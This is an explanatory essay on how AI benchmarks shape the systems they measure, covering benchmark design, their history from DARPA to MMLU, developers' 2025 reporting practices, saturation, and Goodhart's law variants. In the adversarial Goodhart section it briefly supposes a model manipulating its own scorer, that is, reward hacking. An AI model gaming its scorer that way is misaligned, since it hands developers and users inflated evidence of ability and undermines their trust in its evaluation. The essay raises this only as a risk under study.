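# How AI benchmarks shape the systems they measure

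## What a benchmark is and how it feeds back into AI development

An AI benchmark combines a fixed task, a set of test items and a scoring rule so that people can compare AI systems. One benchmark might contain a few thousand exam questions with known answers, and another a few hundred bugs in real software for a system to fix. Researchers cite the scores to show that a new method works, and companies publish them in launch announcements. Regulators have begun to rely on benchmarks too. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* that the European Union's AI Act makes benchmarks one factor in deciding which general-purpose models carry systemic risk.

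Developers also see their system's scores, usually before anyone else does, and can act on them. Scores meant to describe models can therefore end up influencing how the next model is built.

### The parts of a benchmark

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) lists four parts of a benchmark: a task, a dataset split into training and testing portions, a metric and a public leaderboard. This format became standard in AI after DARPA, the American defence research agency, adopted it in the late 1980s. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits released in 1998, is a simple example.

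The task in MNIST is to name the digit, from 0 to 9, in a small grey image. The usual version has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 by 28 pixels, according to *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021). The metric is the share of test images a system gets wrong. Yann LeCun, one of the dataset's creators, kept the leaderboard on his personal website. In February 1999, its error rates ranged from 12.0% for a simple linear classifier to 0.7% for the best neural network, or from 1,200 mistakes to 70.

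The data come in two portions because a system could store all 60,000 training images with their labels, score perfectly on them, and still be unable to read a new 7. Only images from outside the training set can expose that. In symbols, the benchmark score of a system $f$ is its average error on the $n$ test items,

$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

where $x_i$ is a test image, $y_i$ is the right digit, and $\ell$ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. What people want to know is the expected error $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)]$, the rate of mistakes on fresh images from the same source.

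Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together make the first number a good estimate of the second. The test items must be independent of the system, they must be independent draws from a single source, and there must be enough of them. MNIST easily has enough, since with 10,000 test images an error rate of 0.7% has a standard error of less than a tenth of a percentage point. In the original data, census employees had written the training digits and high-school students the test digits, so MNIST's creators shuffled the two groups together before dividing them again, which gave the training and test sets a single source.

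It is much harder to keep the model independent of the test set. Developers build a model, look at its test score, change something and try again. Hardt and Recht describe this as a "closed feedback loop between the practitioner and the test set". After enough rounds the model depends on the test set, even if it was never trained on a test image. In theory this can ruin the estimate, but how often it does in practice is an empirical question.

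Language models make the traditional rules of benchmarking even harder to apply. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt sums up those rules as "Anything goes on the training set. Rank models on the test set." With MNIST, everyone could train on the same 60,000 images. Language models train on enormous crawls of the web, and the people who run a test neither know nor control what a given model has trained on. Hardt compares this to an exam in which a weaker student who crammed may get the same mark as a better one who did not.

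### How a language model is made

What counts as cramming depends on how developers make these models, which they do in stages.

In pretraining, the developer runs a neural network over a vast body of text and adjusts its parameters $\theta$ so that it gets better at predicting each next token (a word or a piece of one). *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, gives the quantity to maximise as

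$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right],$$

that is, the log-probability the model assigns to each token given the ones before it. Most of the model's knowledge comes from this stage. The product is still nearly useless on command: *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages, has the phrase "knowledge without behavior" for it. Many developers now add a further stretch of training on selected material heavy in mathematics and code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats this "mid-training" as a stage of its own, with the purpose of preparing the model for reinforcement learning.

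Next, the developer fine-tunes the model on a much smaller set of instructions paired with good responses, which teaches it to answer in the right form. Some developers also tune the model on preferences. People, or a second model trained to predict people's judgments, pick the better answers, and the developer trains the original model to give more answers like those.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a scorer gives the attempt a reward, and training makes the rewarded kind of attempt more likely. The scorer is often a program. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports comparing an open model family's mathematical answers with known solutions and running its code against test cases, with a reward only if the code passed all of them. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Mellum 2's developers preferred automatic checks because a learned reward model would have added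 noise. As *What Broke & Why* states, however, training cannot reinforce an attempt that the model never makes. The earlier stages of training therefore determine much of what reinforcement learning can achieve.

A task with an automatic scorer of this kind is a reinforcement-learning environment, and it has almost the same structure as a benchmark, with items and a rule for marking them. A developer who wants a higher score on a mathematics benchmark can write thousands of similar problems and train on those. Benchmarks can also influence a model less directly. Eriksson and colleagues note that developers may run benchmarks regularly while developing a model. If two candidate versions differ by three points and the team keeps the higher-scoring one, the benchmark has influenced the model even if no similar problems were in its training data.

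### Construct validity and saturation

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability people take it to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a stand-in for something abstract, such as mathematical reasoning. The benchmark's makers choose a concrete task to represent it and a metric to score the task, and either choice can go wrong.

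Their example is AIME, an American mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators, so the setters pick numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model could do very well on AIME problems and then fail on larger numbers, which language models struggle with. It would therefore be misleading to interpret a high score as "good at mathematics", and much safer to interpret it as "good at competition problems with convenient numbers".

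For this reason, Freiesleben and Zezulka attach validity to the interpretation of a score and not to the test alone. Wider interpretations need more support. The MNIST system's 0.7% error is good evidence of how well it reads new digits from the same mixed pool of writers. It is weaker evidence about an older collection from the US Postal Service, because Hardt and Recht report that some of those digits look unrecognisable even to people. It is hardly evidence at all about reading handwriting in general, including letters and joined-up script, until somebody supplies an argument or a further test. People often supply neither. AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were synonymous with capabilities, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

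A benchmark is saturated when the leading systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. MNIST reached this point long ago. Freiesleben and Zezulka put the accuracy of current methods at about 99.87%, or 13 mistakes in 10,000 images. If another system made 17 mistakes, the difference could easily be due to chance, so it wouldn't show which system reads digits better.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, make the definition stricter. They ask for two things: the top models must be statistically indistinguishable, and their scores must be close to the ceiling. When only the first holds, they call it stagnation. Five models bunched at 30% have not exhausted a benchmark, and a new method may pull them apart again. To put a number on the bunching, they take the gap between the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best $s_5$ and divide it by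 the standard error of that gap:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}.$$

$S$ is close to 1 when the gap between the leading models is too small to distinguish from noise, and close to 0 when the gap is clear. The formula doesn't account for how far the scores are from perfect, so five models tied at 30% would also get a high value. A reader therefore has to check the scores before calling the benchmark saturated.

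In the strict sense, a benchmark is saturated when it can no longer rank several models against one another. Companies use the word more loosely. In its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement of September 2026, OpenAI described the model as "saturating" FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, because that one model scored 98%.

Akhtar and colleagues observe that when a valid benchmark saturates, the task can count as solved. Saturation is a problem when the benchmark has poor construct validity, because every leading system gets nearly full marks but may still lack the ability the benchmark was meant to measure.

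### Four claims about the feedback loop

Bean and colleagues write that benchmarks help determine which model improvements people consider useful, and that they set the direction of future research. Eriksson and colleagues add that benchmarks continuously influence how developers train, fine-tune and apply models. Together, these effects form a loop in which scores guide the choices of developers and researchers, and the systems that result are scored on the same benchmarks. Critics of this loop tend to combine four claims into a single complaint, though each claim needs different evidence.

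1. Developers tune models to popular benchmarks. This is a claim about conduct. It is true if developers choose training data, practice tasks or the final version of a model partly because the choice raises a benchmark score.
2. Such tuning raises scores more than it raises ability. Here two gains have to be compared, so the claim needs a second measure of the ability, such as fresh test items or real work, at which the developer was not aiming. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people aim at it, is the usual reason for expecting the claim to hold.
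3. Benchmarks steer what researchers work on. The evidence for this lies in the behaviour of a whole field: which problems attract papers and money, and which methods people drop. A single model's scores could not settle it.
4. Shared targets make systems alike. The comparison is between systems from different developers, which might fail on the same items or give similar answers to open-ended requests. The claim is also causal. The likeness has to come from the common target, and developers have other things in common, web text above all.

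Developers can tune a model to a benchmark without inflating its score, as an invented example shows. A company sells a model that reads invoices, and the model scores 60% on a popular invoice benchmark. The engineers study its failures and find that most involve tables that run over two pages. They collect 50,000 such documents from other sources and train on them, and the score rises to 80%. A hospital with no connection to the benchmark then tests the old and new models on its own bills and finds that accuracy rises from 58% to 78%. The company deliberately targeted the benchmark, and its customers got a better product. If the hospital's accuracy had risen only to 61%, most of the benchmark gain would have been an artefact of the test, even though the engineers had done the same work.

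So proof that a company trained with a benchmark in mind does not by itself show that its scores are misleading. Defenders of benchmarking can go further and argue that such tuning is the purpose of benchmarking. Hardt grants most of the criticisms but still calls competitive leaderboard climbing the main way machine learning advances.

Similarly, any of the other claims could be true while another is false. Researchers might all focus on one excellent benchmark and make real gains on it, while the areas they neglected suffered. Two companies that never looked at a benchmark could still build models with the same blind spots, because both trained on the same web pages. The claims are not wholly independent, though. If developers hardly tuned to benchmarks at all, there would be little inflation from tuning to find.

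The harm from inflated scores also depends on what people use them for. If the same kind of practice raises every model's score by ten points, the scores overstate ability but still rank the models correctly. A buyer can still use them to choose between two models, but a hospital deciding whether any model can be trusted with its bills would be relying on scores that are ten points too high.

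## How shared benchmarks became the field's measure of progress

In the late 1950s, several American laboratories were building machines to read handwritten letters and digits. Each tested its machine on its own samples, so nobody could say whose method was best. To fix this, Highleyman and Kamentsky, two researchers at Bell Labs, built a scanner that turned handwriting into punch cards and collected 1,800 characters by having 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits (Orr and Kang, *AI as a Sport*, 2024).

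Other laboratories soon wanted copies, and in 1963 Highleyman offered to mail the data to anyone who would pay for duplication and postage. He called the collection an "unintended, incomplete, yet interesting, available and temporary standard" and thought a proper standard would need far more planning.

The cards were still useful. Two other researchers, Bledsoe and Browning, had reported that their method recognised 78.4% of hand-printed characters. When Highleyman and Kamentsky rebuilt the method and ran it on their own data, it recognised 19.6%. The second set of samples may have been harder to read, so the gap doesn't prove that the original figure was wrong. But nobody would have known about the gap without common data. Bledsoe later trained his system on characters from 40 of the writers and tested it on the remaining ten, which Orr and Kang think is probably the first documented split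 between training and test data.

### DARPA and the common task framework

Highleyman's data became a standard because researchers found it convenient. The next step came from funders who no longer trusted what they heard about the research.

DARPA had funded AI since the early 1960s largely on personal reputation. "Fund people, not projects!" was the motto of J. C. R. Licklider, who ran its first computing programmes, and in 1963 the agency gave MIT a single grant of $2.2 million. According to *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history based on archives and 45 interviews, some programme managers lacked the expertise to assess the work, so they watched the speakers at grantees' meetings for signs of nervousness and the other grantees for signs of boredom. The grantees had an understanding that they wouldn't embarrass one another in front of the funder.

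Speech recognition lost funding first. In 1969 John Pierce, a senior Bell Labs executive, published a letter comparing its appeal to funders to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. Funders made one more attempt in the early 1970s but otherwise largely avoided speech and language research until the mid-1980s. Later that decade the market for expert systems, programs that reason from rules written by human specialists, collapsed, and money for AI in general became scarce.

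In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget, proposed a way to fund speech recognition without taking anyone's word for it. Teams would compete on the same task, and the grant would go to whoever scored highest on recordings that none of them had seen. All of them would have to share their methods. This became the common task framework. It had a detailed task definition, common data, a numerical score, and a neutral examiner, the American standards institute now called NIST, which produced the test data and ran the evaluations. (Koch and Peterson credit Sears with the idea. Orr and Kang credit his colleague Charles Wayne, who organised the first contest.)

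Speech systems were scored by the share of words they transcribed correctly. The measure was crude, since dropping "not" from a sentence lowered the score no more than dropping "the", but it produced a clear result almost immediately. Two systems competed in 1987. Carnegie Mellon University entered one built on hand-written rules, and the company BBN Technologies entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that learns from recordings which words are likely given the sounds. The statistical model won narrowly, then won by a wide margin the next year, when five more teams took part. John Makhoul, who helped build it, told Koch and Peterson that linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering".

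Pierce had complained that outsiders couldn't tell progress from salesmanship, and the framework solved that problem for funders. A programme manager who knew nothing about phonetics could now compare this year's error rate with last year's, or one laboratory's with another's. Some officials still weren't persuaded. One replied, "You can not turn water into gasoline, no matter what you measure", which is fair, since good measurement doesn't make a hopeless problem easier. Researchers complained too, and one compared the framework to being back in first grade.

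Researchers nonetheless took to DARPA's shared evaluations. Laboratories began scoring their systems every hour on data they had set aside, and improved them through many small gains. Some joined the evaluations without DARPA funding. In 1992 DARPA and NIST started the Text Retrieval Conference, a yearly workshop series that applied the same approach to searching documents.

Researchers gave up choosing their own questions. DARPA now decided which problems mattered, how to divide them into measurable tasks and what counted as success. Koch and Peterson see this as the beginning of what they call AI's later "monoculture". Whether or not they are right, the feedback loop was in place by about 1990. Scores determined funding, and researchers checked their scores many times a day.

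### From speech contests to ImageNet and MMLU

Contests soon spread to other parts of AI and no longer needed a government sponsor. Academic conferences held their own, and companies gradually replaced DARPA as the source of prize money. Researchers could also take data from public collections such as the University of California, Irvine (UCI) Machine Learning Repository. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2024) lists it alongside newer providers such as Kaggle and Hugging Face. Researchers who use a repository of this kind download the answers along with the questions and score their own results, without an outside examiner.

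The Netflix Prize of 2006 showed how many people a public leaderboard could attract. Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, released 100 million film ratings and offered $1 million to anyone who could improve the accuracy of its recommendations by 10%. More than 50,000 people from 186 countries took part. A team led by researchers at AT&T reached the target in 2009 by combining 104 algorithms, but Netflix never used the winning system. Its engineers judged that the extra accuracy didn't justify the work of running something so complicated. By then the company was also moving to streaming, where it could observe what people watched instead of relying on their ratings.

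ImageNet had more lasting consequences. It was a collection of about 1.3 million photographs, labelled by online workers according to the objects in them, with an annual contest. Neural networks were out of fashion in the 2000s because they were slow and unreliable to train. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the contest with an error rate more than ten percentage points lower than any rival's. Its design closely resembled that of a network from 1989. The main novelty was training on graphics cards, which let its makers increase the number of adjustable parameters from about 10,000 to 60 million. Koch and Peterson counted publications in 14 leading AI venues and found that work on neural networks began rising sharply in 2013, while work on competing methods stayed flat.

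The 1987 speech contest and the 2012 image contest are the best evidence in favour of benchmarking. In both, a method that many experts looked down on publicly beat the favourites under rules everyone had accepted beforehand. Without the contests, peer reviewers would probably have taken longer to accept these methods.

For language, researchers combined many tests into one. GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) covers several tasks in English, such as recognising paraphrases and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. SuperGLUE followed in 2019 with harder tasks, after systems had overtaken non-expert people on GLUE. MMLU, published in 2020, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, many from professional and academic exams.

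MMLU's competitors share only a test, because it measures what a model has already learned in pretraining, whereas contestants in the DARPA and ImageNet competitions also shared training data. By the time Google launched its Gemini models in 2023, such tests had become a way to address the public. Google tested Gemini on more than 50 benchmarks, claimed the best result yet on 30 of them, and announced that Gemini had passed human performance on MMLU. Customers and investors could follow these numbers as easily as DARPA's managers had followed word accuracy.

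### How research concentrated on a few datasets, 2015–2020

Researchers publish new datasets all the time, but most never become common standards. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) measured how unevenly researchers used existing datasets. They took their data from Papers With Code, a catalogue run by Facebook AI Research and volunteers that links papers to tasks and datasets. Their analysis of concentration covers 133 tasks, such as image generation or machine translation, and 49,008 uses of 2,063 datasets.

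For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, the statistic economists use for income inequality. If a task has $n$ datasets, $x_i$ is the number of times papers used dataset $i$, and $\bar x$ is the average number of uses, then

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i - x_j|}{2n(n-1)\,\bar x}.$$

The Gini coefficient is 0 if a task's papers use all its datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. By 2020, the median task had a coefficient of 0.60, the same as a task with four datasets where one is used 70 times and the others 10 times each. After adjusting for the size and age of each task's research community, Koch and colleagues estimate that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. Concentration rose more slowly in language research, and whether it rose there at all depended on the statistical model.

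Researchers also often used datasets created for other tasks. In half of the computer-vision communities, these made up at least 71.9% of dataset use. In image generation, only 7.49% of papers tested on a dataset made for that task. A shortage of datasets can't fully explain this, because most communities had created more datasets than they had imported, then left many of their own unused. In AIhub's interview *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), Bernard Koch suggests that a researcher may know of a more suitable dataset and still choose the famous one, because a paper needs a recognised dataset to be taken seriously.

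Twelve institutions, most of them Western, introduced the datasets that accounted for more than half of the 43,140 uses in this part of the study. Koch and colleagues suspect that this gives those institutions influence over what the field works on, but say they haven't tested this.

None of this shows that concentration did damage. Some concentration is to be expected, because a research community has to work on a dataset for a while to find out whether it is any good, and only a few organisations own large stores of medical records or driving logs. Koch told AIhub that the study gauged the extent of the risks, not whether they had materialised. The study also describes a period that is over, when a typical paper presented a system built for one task and academic papers were still the main place to report a score.

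### What developers reported in 2025

Company announcements have since taken over much of that role. For *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded by hand the 231 benchmarks they found in the announcements of 139 models released in 2025 by 11 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Of those benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared for only one model.

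A few benchmarks were much more common than the rest. Baack and colleagues rank them by the geometric mean of the number of developers and the number of models, so that a company with dozens of releases can't put its favourite benchmark at the top on its own. The table shows some of the top benchmarks, with separate rankings for Western and Chinese developers.

| Benchmark | Content | Overall rank | Western developers | Chinese developers |
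|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| GPQA Diamond | Expert-written science questions | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder version of MMLU | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| MMMU | College-level questions with images | 6 | 2 | 30 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Specialist academic questions | 9 | 12 | 8 |

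AIME 2025, the most common benchmark in release announcements, appeared in only 46.8% of them. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%.

Mathematics dominates the most popular benchmarks, though its share depends on how they are classified. Baack and colleagues label ten of the top fifteen as tests of mathematics, which seems too generous. Only four of the ten are purely mathematical, and the label also covers GPQA Diamond, whose questions the same study divides into chemistry, physics and biology. Four out of fifteen is still a lot for one subject, and mathematics also makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam. By contrast, Baack and colleagues found that none of the 231 benchmarks dealt with bias or safety, which developers usually leave to more technical documents. During the year, announcements began to feature mathematics and coding less often and agentic work,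 such as planning and using software tools, more often.

Developers also disagreed about what the same benchmark measured. LiveCodeBench's makers describe it as a programming test, but developers presented it as one in only 53.7% of the announcements that used it. Other announcements listed it under "reasoning", and xAI at one point listed it under "cost-efficient intelligence".

Benchmark authors increasingly work in the industry whose systems they assess. Across all 231 benchmarks, 43.9% of authors had industry affiliations and 39.0% had academic ones. For benchmarks published in 2025, the shares were 49.3% and 33.0%, and for the 2025 benchmarks that Western developers used, they were 64.5% and 27.9%. Developers had fully or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' scores, whereas under DARPA's arrangement the evaluator had no competing system. OpenAI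 alone accounted for ten of the 36.

An author's employer matters more because criticism doesn't reliably push out bad tests. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published, peer-reviewed evidence. Those subjects make up less than a fifth of the exam. More than 60% of the benchmark's appearances in the 2025 announcements came after that report. Nearly half the year remained, so the figure doesn't show that use increased, but it does show that developers kept using the exam. Baack and colleagues conclude that criticism of a benchmark's quality has little effect on its popularity.

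### In what sense benchmarks are shared

Koch and colleagues found research concentrating on a few datasets, while Baack and colleagues describe benchmark use as fragmented. These findings can both be true, because a Gini coefficient, which measures inequality, is high when a few datasets get most of the use and many get hardly any. The announcements of 2025 show the same pattern, with AIME 2025 among the most used benchmarks and 89 others appearing only once.

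Developers are under less obligation to use the same tests than they once were. A speech team in 1988 had to take DARPA's test to get its grant. A vision researcher in 2018 could choose among datasets, but risked being ignored for choosing an obscure one. A company launching a model now can leave out any result it likes. As a result, perhaps fifteen benchmarks are widely shared, and some of those only within one country's industry, judging by MMMU's ranks of 2 and 30. Developers choose for themselves among some two hundred others.

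Most of the 146 benchmarks that only one developer used were made by somebody else. Developers made 36 benchmarks themselves, so even if all 36 were among the 146, at least 110 came from elsewhere. Developers choose which of these tests to show, so they can make a model look better without cheating. A company that runs a hundred tests and publishes its ten best results will look impressive with an average model.

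The same freedom limits what we can learn from the 63.2% figure, which covers only the benchmarks developers announce. Baack and colleagues think companies probably run others internally, so two developers whose announcements barely overlap may be tracking many of the same scores during development. If so, the common pressure on their systems is greater than the announcements suggest.

### How long benchmarks stay useful

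The core also changes quickly. Of the benchmarks that developers highlighted in 2025, 71.9% had come out within the previous three years, and OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, the seventh most popular, early in 2026. Saturation is one reason to replace a benchmark. To estimate how common it is, Akhtar and colleagues applied their saturation index $S$ to 60 text-based benchmarks, drawn from 61 reports that large developers had published since 2022 and from other widely cited benchmarks. Of the 60, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which they classify as high saturation.

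Akhtar and colleagues' ranking of benchmarks by saturation is more reliable than their finding that nearly half have a high saturation index. To keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results, they calculate the standard error as if a test with $n$ questions had only $\sqrt{n}$. Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88% on 10,000 questions. By the usual formula, the gap is more than four standard errors, and $S$ is practically zero. With 100 effective questions, the gap is less than half a standard error, and $S$ is about 0.8, which counts as "high saturation". When Akhtar and colleagues repeated the analysis with the full number of questions, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, but their order from least to most saturated hardly changed. A high index can also mean that progress has stalled, so some of the 29 benchmarks with a high index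 may be far from solved.

Older benchmarks seem somewhat more likely to be saturated. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, against 54.5% of those more than five years old. That trend isn't statistically significant alone, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors when Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the factors together. The other was size, with larger tests less saturated. This is partly a result of the formula, since more questions mean a smaller standard error and so a lower $S$ for the same gap in scores. Small tests still have a practical problem, because each question has a large effect on the score. AIME, the most popular benchmark of 2025, has 30 problems a year, so each is worth more than three percentage points.

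After allowing for a benchmark's age, Akhtar and colleagues found no significant association between saturation and either measure of popularity, citations or appearances in developers' reports. This is some evidence against the idea that benchmarks saturate because developers aim at them. The researchers nevertheless favour a version of that idea, in which years of cumulative exposure bring the top scores together, but they acknowledge that their data can't establish the cause. Models also improved over those years, and that alone would push up scores on old tests.

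Akhtar and colleagues also found no protective effect from keeping test questions private, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did this, too few for a firm conclusion. Benchmarks written by experts held up better than others of similar age. The study's sampling method may make benchmarks look more durable than they are. Benchmarks drawn from developers' reports had to appear in at least five reports, and all 60 needed a reasonably current leaderboard. A benchmark that developers exhausted and abandoned within a few months could easily have been left out.

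## Goodhart's law and what happens when a measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law began as a remark about monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but couldn't set it directly, so several tried to control the quantity of money instead. A country can count its money in more than one way, for example with or without certain bank deposits. Each central bank chose the measure that had tracked national income, and hence inflation, most steadily until then.

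Charles Goodhart was then an adviser at the Bank of England. In *Goodhart’s law* (2018), a first-person account of the episode, he recalls that many of these relationships had broken down by 1975. The oil shock and other upheavals of 1973–74 would have weakened them anyway, but he found it remarkable that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that central banks had made their targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, he proposed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for the purpose of control.

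Goodhart calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. Luck could also explain part of what he saw. Central banks had picked each target because it looked the steadiest of several candidates, and a record like that usually owes something to luck. The chosen target would probably have become less steady afterwards even if nobody had reacted to it. Reaction and luck are also the two competing explanations whenever a benchmark score turns out to be too high.

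Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, made a similar claim about social statistics. According to Campbell's law, the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more they will be tempted to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) quote this law in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* and think it arguably came before Goodhart's. The most familiar wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In *'Improving ratings'* (1997), she was writing about the growing number of national audits of teaching, research and administration at British universities.

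The three statements make different claims, though people often treat them as one. If companies choose coding assistants by their score on a programming benchmark, Goodhart's claim is that the relationship between higher scores and time saved for programmers tends to break down once developers compete on the score. Campbell adds that the work itself suffers, as when developers stop fixing faults that the benchmark doesn't cover. Strathern's version is about the measure, and it is the bluntest because it leaves out Goodhart's "tend to". Taken literally, it rules out cases like the invented invoice company described earlier, whose product improved along with its score.

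### Four ways a score and an ability come apart

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as one in which optimising a proxy causes its statistical relationship with the real goal to collapse. They distinguish four mechanisms.

In the regressional variant, the metric $M$ is the goal $G$ plus some random error:

$$M = G + \text{noise}.$$

Selecting for a high $M$ means selecting partly for high $G$ and partly for lucky noise. Suppose a team has ten versions of a model, each of which would solve 60% of AIME-style mathematics problems in the long run, and tests them all on 30 problems. The standard error of each score is about nine percentage points. If these errors are independent, the best of the ten will typically solve about 22 problems instead of 18, and the team will report 73% for a model whose true rate is 60%.

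Manheim and Garrabrant say that this effect is unavoidable with any imperfect metric, but *Embedded Agency* (2019), a theoretical paper on AI agents, calls it the easiest variant to beat. They can both be right, because the winning score will always be too high on average, but someone who knows how much noise there is can calculate the average excess and subtract it.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds over the ordinary range of scores fails at the far end. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Humanity's Last Exam may have such a limit. If FutureHouse was right that 29% of the exam's answers in text-only chemistry and biology are faulty, a model that answered all of those questions correctly would score about 71% on them. A higher score can reflect more knowledge up to that point, but a model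 that scores above it must be giving some wrong answers that match the answer key. Nobody would notice the problem while every model was scoring 20%, which fits the view in *Embedded Agency* that extremal effects are harder to anticipate than regressional ones.

Both of these can happen when a team only picks among finished models, but causal Goodhart requires someone to intervene. Score and ability may rise together because something else drives both, and a developer may then find a way to raise the score without improving the ability. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of training against a learned model of quality, illustrates this with answer length. Suppose informative answers tend to be both longer and better. A scoring model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and a developer who trains against it will get longer answers that are no better.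 This could happen on any benchmark that a model grades.

In Manheim and Garrabrant's classroom example, pupils' marks on two tests are correlated, partly because some pupils are good at taking tests in general. If a teacher trains that general skill, the correlation will probably fall. The equivalent for a language model might be practice at multiple-choice questions, which could raise its score on every multiple-choice benchmark without adding any knowledge, so a second benchmark in the same format wouldn't expose the problem.

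Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with goals of its own. The standard story, which may not be true, is that British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it. With benchmarks, the person relying on the score wants a good model, while the developer wants a sale. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, describe two cases from large AI companies:

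- Meta released its Llama 4 models in 2025. Yann LeCun, formerly the company's chief AI scientist, later told an interviewer that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. A customer who chose any one of those models could not expect the whole set of scores.
- OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark it used to promote its o3 model in December 2024. OpenAI and the benchmark's maker, Epoch AI, had agreed to keep their partnership secret until o3's release. They had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the benchmark.

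Branford and Kraft treat both as warning signals, but the evidence is much stronger in the first, where LeCun described something the team had done. The FrontierMath arrangement gave OpenAI an opportunity to cheat and outsiders good reason to distrust the result, but it doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems.

The second party could also be the model itself, manipulating its scorer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes this as unlikely in its 2022 experiments because the models were too weak, and warns that its results might not hold for stronger ones.

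*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, an online response to an earlier version of this list, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be useful and that the regressional variant doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is historically fair, since Goodhart was describing the effects of control. The regressional variant is still worth keeping for benchmarks, because luck and manipulation can produce the same inflated score but need different remedies. A test with 3,000 questions would remove most of the luck in the AIME example, but it wouldn't stop a company from entering a different model for each test.

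*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the harm from targeting a measure depends on the size of its errors at the extremes. If a thousand models had ability and luck that both followed bell curves of the same width, the top scorer would be lucky as well as able, but on average half of its lead over the typical model would be real, so choosing high scorers would still make sense. If five of those models had seen the answers and gained 40 points, they would probably fill the top places whatever their ability, and picking the winner would be little better than picking at random.

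El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when optimising a metric too far does not help the goal, and strong when it harms the goal. The law is more likely to hold when the metric's errors have a long tail, meaning that very large errors are not extremely rare. A benchmark with modest noise in every score may therefore be safer to compete on than one that is accurate for almost every model but very wrong for a few.

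### When everyone games the score

If every developer inflates its scores, the inflation might cancel out. Goodhart returned to a problem of this kind nearly fifty years after his remark. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) considers a statistician who fits a prediction formula to honest data and then publishes it. People who will be assessed with the formula can alter their data, at a cost, to get a better prediction.

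Suppose the formula adds $\beta$ points to a person's prediction for each unit of some feature, and faking $a$ units takes effort worth $\tfrac{c}{2}a^2$ points, so each further bit of faking takes more effort than the last. A person will fake until the effort of the next bit equals the points it adds, which happens at $a = \beta/c$ and raises the prediction by $\beta^2/c$. With $\beta = 2$ and $c = 4$, everyone fakes half a unit and gains one point, for effort worth half a point.

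Because everyone gains the same amount, the ranking stays correct, and a statistician who knows how hard it is to fake can subtract one point from every prediction. But an honest person would lose the point too, so nobody has a reason to stop faking. Hennessy and Goodhart describe this as an inefficient equilibrium, in which people keep manipulating their data even though it leaves none of them better off.

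The cancellation depends on companies having equal costs. If a richer company could fake at half the cost, with $c = 2$, it would gain two points and overtake an equally good rival. Unlike the statistician Hennessy and Goodhart describe, benchmark organisers also don't know what it costs each developer to raise its score without improving its model.

### Reactivity and performativity

Faking is only one response to being ranked. Sociologists use the word reactivity for any change in people's behavior caused by being measured or ranked. Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied it in American law schools, which the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* ranks every year. Their 2007 article, *Rankings and Reactivity*, draws on interviews with people who worked there.

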